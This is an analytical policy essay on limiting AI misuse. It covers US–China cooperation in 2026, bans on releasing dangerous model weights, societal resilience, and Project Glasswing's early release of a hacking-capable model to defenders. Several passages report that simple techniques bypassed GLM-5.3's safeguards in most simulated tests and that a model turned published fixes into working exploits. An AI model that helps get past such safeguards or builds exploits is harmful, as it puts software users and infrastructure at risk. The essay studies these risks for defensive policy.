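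Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004 after the exposure of Khan's network, requires every country to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, to secure related materials and to control exports. Most countries have reported some relevant laws, but enforcement is uneven and the committee that oversees the resolution can't punish anyone. The resolution would be easier to extend to AI because it depends only on governments being able to police their own territory, not on a scarce material. It also forbids governments to give non-state actors "any form of support" in getting these weapons, which arguably already covers giving a group an AI model so that it can make a biological weapon. The ban wouldn't cover a company that publishes a general-purpose model for everyone.

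The Nunn–Lugar programme began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The United States paid for former Soviet republics to guard and dismantle their weapons. The programme deactivated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up all of theirs. In 1994, American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for more than twenty bombs. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013. The idea that a country can protect itself by improving a rival's security carries over to AI. The United States could publish good methods for guarding model weights, and would benefit if Chinese laboratories used them. The funding and the removal of material don't carry over, because China doesn't need American money and removing a file of model weights from one building does nothing about copies elsewhere.

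Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection on non-state actors, attributes the nuclear system's success to three things: controls on materials, duties on governments to regulate people and companies under their jurisdiction, and the major powers' agreement that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng doubts that this experience can be applied directly to AI, which is cheap, commercial and already widespread. That is a strong objection to relying on material controls, but duties on governments and a shared taboo don't depend on scarcity.

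### Chip controls aimed at a partner

The United States designed its chip controls mainly to hold China back, so any Chinese official who helped find smuggled chips would be enforcing a policy against Chinese companies. Washington tightened the rules again three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calling America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He also says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. American licences and location checks would not cover chips made by China, so only Beijing could stop their sale to a pariah state.

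The United States and China could agree to keep chips from a shared list of rogue actors while the United States continues to restrict sales to China. So far, they have kept chips out of their AI talks altogether. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American trade representative said in September that export controls were excluded, though they are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Excluding them lets the talks go ahead, but it also means the two governments are not discussing how to stop chips from reaching rogue actors.

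The United States and China would also struggle to agree on a list of rogue actors. The United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, while China still treats it as a serious threat. They disagree more about pariah states, because North Korea is China's ally. China voted for a series of United Nations sanctions on North Korea up to 2017, then joined Russia in vetoing new ones in 2022. They agree more about Iran. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that both leaders want Iran to keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The two countries are therefore more likely to cooperate against terrorists and criminals than against states that one of them protects.

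### Proposals from American and Chinese specialists

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Members of both delegations wrote the Brookings collection, which covers only non-state actors and so avoids the quarrel over North Korea. Kyle Chan makes three proposals in the collection.

He wants the United States and China to adopt common safeguards against dangerous biological, chemical and cyber uses, so that a malicious user refused by an American model can't turn to a Chinese one, or the reverse. He also wants them to share information about people who try to misuse models, including their behaviour, examples of their prompts and perhaps their identities. Finally, he proposes emergency hotlines and regular conversations in quiet times, so that officials already know one another when a crisis comes.

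Sharing information about suspects is fairly realistic. In September, China's foreign ministry reported that the two countries' police had jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and their ingredients, with dozens of arrests in both countries. Hackers are a more sensitive subject than drug dealers, since either government may employ some of them. The other side could also learn from a detailed report about an attack what the defender can detect. Officials would probably share the names of ordinary extortionists long before evidence about anyone who might work for a spy agency.

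Qi Haotian supports the proposals on three conditions. Cooperation should address specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or help with designing pathogens, and leave out political values. It should grow in small steps that build working relationships. And it should not hold back legitimate development, especially in poorer countries. This last condition resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons expected civilian nuclear technology in return. The condition would be difficult to reconcile with an American rule that makes it harder for Thailand or Brazil to buy chips. Zheng adds that cooperation between two countries isn't enough, because malicious users will look for whichever country regulates least. Zheng therefore wants to take any bilateral understanding to the United Nations.

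Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, is more doubtful. He points out that laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and that nobody has devised a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He still sees promise in screening customers who order synthetic DNA and in having leading scientists watch for suspicious work by their colleagues. But he thinks such efforts will succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and suggests that China and Taiwan need a settlement both can accept. If cooperation on AI has to wait for that, it may come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they settled the division of Germany. O'Hanlon's point about physical sites applies less to frontier training, which needs huge data centres, than to a group running a model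 on one server.

### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the most on AI. Bessent had proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to China's foreign ministry, the two sides then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also plan to compare methods of testing advanced models.

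Trump's position on AI guardrails shifted during the autumn. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him on the eve of the September talks as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting he told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

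Bessent described a more definite result: humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and no major operation should begin without them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi called for closer communication about AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentions any agreement on terrorists' use of AI, chip smuggling or open-weight models. Requiring human involvement could still help if a rogue actor forged an attack to start a war, because an official could stop to ask who was really responsible.

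The victim would naturally use the incident channel to ask the rival whether it was responsible. But a guilty government would deny an attack just as an innocent one would, so a denial alone is almost no evidence of innocence. In the earlier example, ten rogue groups were also suspects and strong evidence made the rival 67 per cent likely to be guilty. Suppose the rival then hands over server records that are five times as likely to exist if it is innocent as if it is guilty. The odds of guilt fall from 2:1 to 2:5, a probability of about 29 per cent, and a victim that retaliates only when guilt is at least 60 per cent likely would hold back. The records would have to be hard to fake, for instance because a cloud company in another country held matching ones.

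A channel for AI alerts also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to. Public statements as of mid-November didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

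### Banning the release of dangerous weights

A more ambitious proposal is to ban the release of weights for any model with the skill of an expert virologist. Companies could still sell access to such a model, refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. The ban would do more than chip controls to keep small groups from getting help with biological weapons, because they need only a server and the downloaded weights to run a model.

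Its effect depends on nearly everyone taking part. Suppose two countries each expect harm worth 100 if either keeps releasing such models, and 30 if both stop. A country that stops also loses 20 in business and influence. The table shows one country's total loss.

| | The other country stops | The other country keeps releasing |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 50 | 120 |
| This country keeps releasing | 100 | 100 |

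Neither country gains by cheating once the other has stopped open releases, because its own release brings the danger back. But each risks being the only one to stop. With these invented numbers, a government should stop if it thinks the other is more than 29 per cent likely to do the same. If it would lose 50 by stopping, the figure rises to 71 per cent. China would probably lose more than the United States, since its companies use open releases to win users abroad. If a company in a third country keeps releasing equally capable models, the harm stays at 100 whatever the two powers do, and stopping brings them a loss with no benefit.

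Drawing the line is also difficult. The leading model beat most expert virologists on a written test in 2025, so some downloadable models may by now be over a line based on that test. Yet mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory. Laboratory trials would be a more meaningful basis for the line, but the results of Active Site's summer 2025 trial appeared only in 2026, after companies had released better models. Governments would probably have to use written tests with secret questions and accept that they would sometimes block a harmless model. A developer could keep its release legal by leaving hazardous virology out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse.

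The United States would also be asking for restrictions on open models that it doesn't impose at home. Its voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk exclude open models, and American companies also publish model weights.

### What each side could check

An agreement between rivals to ban releases has a major advantage because violations are public. Anyone can download the model and test it, so neither government would have to take the other's word about what had happened. Detecting a violation doesn't undo the release, so governments would still need to test models beforehand and punish companies that ignored the results.

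Outsiders cannot easily see whether other commitments are kept. If Beijing promised that its laboratories would protect unreleased model weights from thieves, American officials would have to inspect the laboratories to confirm this, and the inspectors might learn secrets or find ways to break in later. Chinese inspectors at laboratories in California would pose the same risk.

| Form of cooperation | What a government can check for itself | What is still missing |
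|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Whether anyone answers and the information fits its own evidence | Staff and an agreed threshold for alerts |
| Information on suspects | Whether tips lead to real accounts or arrests | Agreement on who counts as a terrorist |
| Common safeguards | How the other country's public models respond to tests | A shared standard |
| Ban on releasing dangerous weights | Whether a published model exceeds the limit | The limit itself, and testing before release |
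| Protection of secret weights | Very little | Inspections that don't expose the laboratory |
| Accounting for all advanced chips | Some of the chips its own companies make | A register covering both countries' chips |
| Not passing models to proxies | Very little before an attack | A way to trace copies |

The United States and China can begin hotlines and joint police work while they still distrust each other, since either can withdraw without losing much if the other behaves badly. A joint record of all advanced chips would take much longer to arrange. It would need location checks that neither side could fake, and neither is likely to trust a tracking system designed by the other. They would have to develop the equipment together or let each side take apart random samples of it. They would also have to agree on what to do about the chips already smuggled into China.

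## What if advanced AI spreads anyway?

Even close cooperation between the United States and China couldn't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If every dangerous capability eventually reaches anyone with a server, controls on chips and weights can only delay the spread. Toner therefore wants governments to put less effort into preventing the spread of AI and more into preparing for it.

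### Why controls on a fixed capability wear out

In her reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner accepts most of their case. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people would try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger.

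Her objection rests on the difference between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. Few organisations can afford to build the largest models, so a government can watch them all. To control a fixed capability, it has to watch everyone who can reach it, and as costs fall there are more developers, computers and files to watch each year.

Toner imagines a world in which engineers keep finding ways to make a small nuclear weapon from less uranium, with less enrichment. At first, inspectors only have to watch large enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone who owns enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They intrude on far more people but catch a smaller share of the weapons. She argues that AI, unlike uranium, does follow this pattern. To stop a group from running a downloaded model on one server, a government would have to know what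 every small server was computing.

This argument doesn't apply to keeping AI from a rival power, which mostly depends on controlling the most advanced systems. Toner is pessimistic about using features built into chips against terrorists, but sees promise in using them to verify agreements between the United States and China. She also doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape control. People have long adapted to criminals with new tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves.

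### Using the adaptation buffer

During the adaptation buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators change their practices, building the abilities of the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening synthetic DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

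Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by predicting the capability earlier. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their systems, and an open-weight model with a new hacking ability appears six months after the first closed one. If the hospitals start when the closed model appears, they are exposed for 12 months. Delaying the open model by six months would halve that, as would a forecast that got the hospitals to start six months earlier. Toner supports both, and values the current practice of keeping the newest models private.

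Forecasts can be wrong, though. Toner thought that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do this. Active Site's laboratory trial in summer 2025 then found no clear benefit to novices. Anyone who started preparing because of OpenAI's warning had more time than expected, which is safer than having less.

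### The cost of stricter controls

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more worried about what governments would do to keep nonproliferation working. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose "extraordinary" interventions, meaning measures that restrict people before there is evidence of harm, burden companies for what malicious users might do, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification they want for it.

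Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest by this standard, and think voluntary testing before release could help defenders. But a government determined to keep a capability from spreading would also have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps limit where researchers could travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong controls to state in advance where they would stop.

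Their main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent shows that a government can overestimate a technology's danger and underestimate its benefit. It is less informative about a model that could help start an epidemic, because criminals mostly use encryption to hide crimes, not to commit them.

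Automated tools that search software for flaws are a closer comparison. They have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions cause harm. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

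Leicht and Phillips-Robins also explain why governments neglect resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience requires money from legislators, cooperation between agencies, and work by thousands of hospitals and utilities, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. One example is Washington's brief ban on Mythos in June 2026, which they say was a response to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common among openly available models.

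### Where adaptation can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to disaster into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Chip controls, security for weights and safeguards on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes those two have happened and acts on the other three.

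For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, the measures might work like this:

1. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. Countries could agree to help one another prosecute attackers, and utilities could get better at detecting intruders.
2. Defence makes an attempt less likely to cause harm. Utilities could use AI to find and fix flaws, and warn one another about attacks.
3. Remedy limits the damage once the power is off. Hospitals could keep generators, and engineers could rehearse restarting the grid.

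Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls, much as countries both cut carbon emissions and build flood defences. They also see an advantage in adaptation because it doesn't restrict useful work. Removing virology from a model may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and doctors, which installing a backup generator in a hospital does not. However, adaptation takes time, and societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them.

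### Project Glasswing as a test

Anthropic followed a plan close to Toner's when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Attackers could download a similar model by the end of August. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The model has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would fit on three of the 141-gigabyte chips used in the earlier examples. In September, Anthropic's researchers wrote that models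 with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

The head start therefore lasted just under five months. It may have been somewhat longer for the hardest attacks, because *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a wider gap across many tests. Anthropic's lead over other closed models was much shorter. In April, AISI recorded unusually large jumps in hacking ability in both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But OpenAI could still refuse requests and close accounts, which nobody can do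 with a downloaded model.

No one is known to have stolen the weights of Mythos Preview. The delay ended because another company trained a comparable model, and better security at Anthropic couldn't have prevented that.

Defenders found far more flaws in those months than they fixed. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Some partners fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic gave no total for the partners' fixes.

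The record is worse for open-source software, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as rated. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the latest count of fixes in Anthropic's public record by VulnCheck, a security company.

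| Date in 2026 | Who had a model of this type | Confirmed open-source fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic and selected partners | Not yet reported |
| 22 May | Anthropic, about 50 partners and other closed developers | 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers |
| Late August | Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 | No count |
| September | Anyone | 202 of the 2,736 flaws in the public record |
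| November | Anyone | 217 |

These counts probably miss some fixes. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and by September Anthropic had updated the public record only twice. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about that, attackers could already get similar help from other models, and the buffer was even shorter.

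How much a longer delay helps depends on how many people are available to make repairs, and they are in short supply. If maintainers fix 20 flaws a week, they will fix 400 during a 20-week delay. Doubling the delay would let them fix 800, but so would doubling their weekly pace, and the faster pace would continue after the delay ended. Companies repairing their own code have shown that a faster pace is possible. Customers of a related Anthropic service used a less capable model to fix over 2,100 flaws in the service's first three weeks. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs to users.

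Open release also helped defenders. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for free. Axios reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

So far the spread of these abilities has caused strain but no catastrophe. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. Most of what he describes is the discovery of flaws, which would also happen early in a successful defence. Two months is too short to tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more from GLM-5.3.

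### When a delay is worth most

Glasswing dealt with a relatively easy case, because a software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every user. Other dangers favour the attacker much more strongly. Someone with a contagious pathogen needs to release it only once, while a government has to protect a whole population. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the steps an attacker takes after getting advice from a model, by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. That is sensible, but it is also nonproliferation, applied to laboratory supplies instead of AI.

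Infrastructure is hard to defend because its software flaws can take a long time to fix. A power company can't shut down a control system whenever someone finds a flaw, and a small water utility may have nobody who knows how to install the repair. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) suggests using AI systems that learn how a grid normally behaves and react to anything unusual, which would protect equipment that still has known flaws. He notes that small utilities would need tested tools and public support to use them.

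Even a fast repair can put users at risk if the fix is published before they receive it. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into attacks before users received them. The experiment cost over $100,000 to set up, but each version then took two days at most. The same method failed against Google's Chrome. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out.

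A short delay can be decisive if it gives defenders the time they still need. If software companies need six months and have five, one more month is enough. But if a vaccine programme needs five years, one month hardly matters, and only a much longer delay would help. Rapid AI progress makes each month more valuable, because defenders with the newest models would be further ahead of attackers using old ones, but it could also bring several new dangers at once. Toner says that if this happened within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't like society's chances.

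Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than her title, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests. She doesn't oppose securing chips and weights, and she favours limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent that spread indefinitely, but their case for deterrence may not require it. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as a way to gain a few years until governments can verify an agreement, and that would require keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors only for those years. When Toner questions other supporters of nonproliferation, she often finds that they have only a year or two of delay in mind.

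They still disagree about what to do if the delay ends before defences are ready. Someone who thinks nonproliferation is indispensable would extend the controls to smaller computers and older models. Toner would accept the spread and speed up work on defences. The evidence from Glasswing supports her view on hacking, since a capable competitor ended the delay within months. The case for keeping controls longer is stronger in biology, because defences take years to build and an open release can't be undone.

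### How resilience affects deterrence

Bernardi and colleagues connect avoidance to deterrence by denial and by punishment. Limiting the damage can also deter a state, even if its victim gets no better at identifying the attacker. In the earlier example with ten other suspects, a rival attacked because the attack was worth 50 to it and the expected punishment was only 30. Spare transformers and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid wouldn't change the expected punishment, but they would make the attack less valuable. If they cut its value by more than 40 per cent, to below 30, the rival would hold back.

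How far resilience reduces the value of an attack depends on the attacker's aims. A state that wants to delay an enemy's army needs the ports to stay closed for weeks, so quick repairs spoil its plan. An extortionist has little leverage over a hospital that can restore its records from a backup. A cult bent on killing may attack regardless, as Aum Shinrikyo did after repeated failures, in which case resilience would save lives but not deter the attack.

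Resilience should also reduce the pressure on leaders to retaliate before they know who attacked them. A president might feel unable to wait for investigators after a month without electricity, but waiting is much easier if hospitals keep working and the power returns within a day. Waiting matters because evidence arrives late. In an earlier example, a rival's server records cut the chance that it was guilty from 67 to 29 per cent, but they can't prevent a mistaken war if the victim has already retaliated. A group that forges evidence to start such a war needs the forgery to go undetected only until the victim retaliates, so a patient victim is harder to fool. No large AI-assisted attack has yet tested this reasoning.

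Less damage may weaken the threat of punishment, however, because states tend to retaliate in proportion to an attack. Suppose resilience cuts the rival's gain from 50 to 20, but the victim now responds half as severely. The rival's expected punishment falls from 30 to 15, so the attack is still worth making, whereas a punishment of 30 would have deterred it. The country would suffer more attacks than if it had kept the threat at full strength, though each would do far less harm than a month-long blackout. A government could reduce this problem by making clear that it will respond to what an attacker tried to do, even if the defences held.
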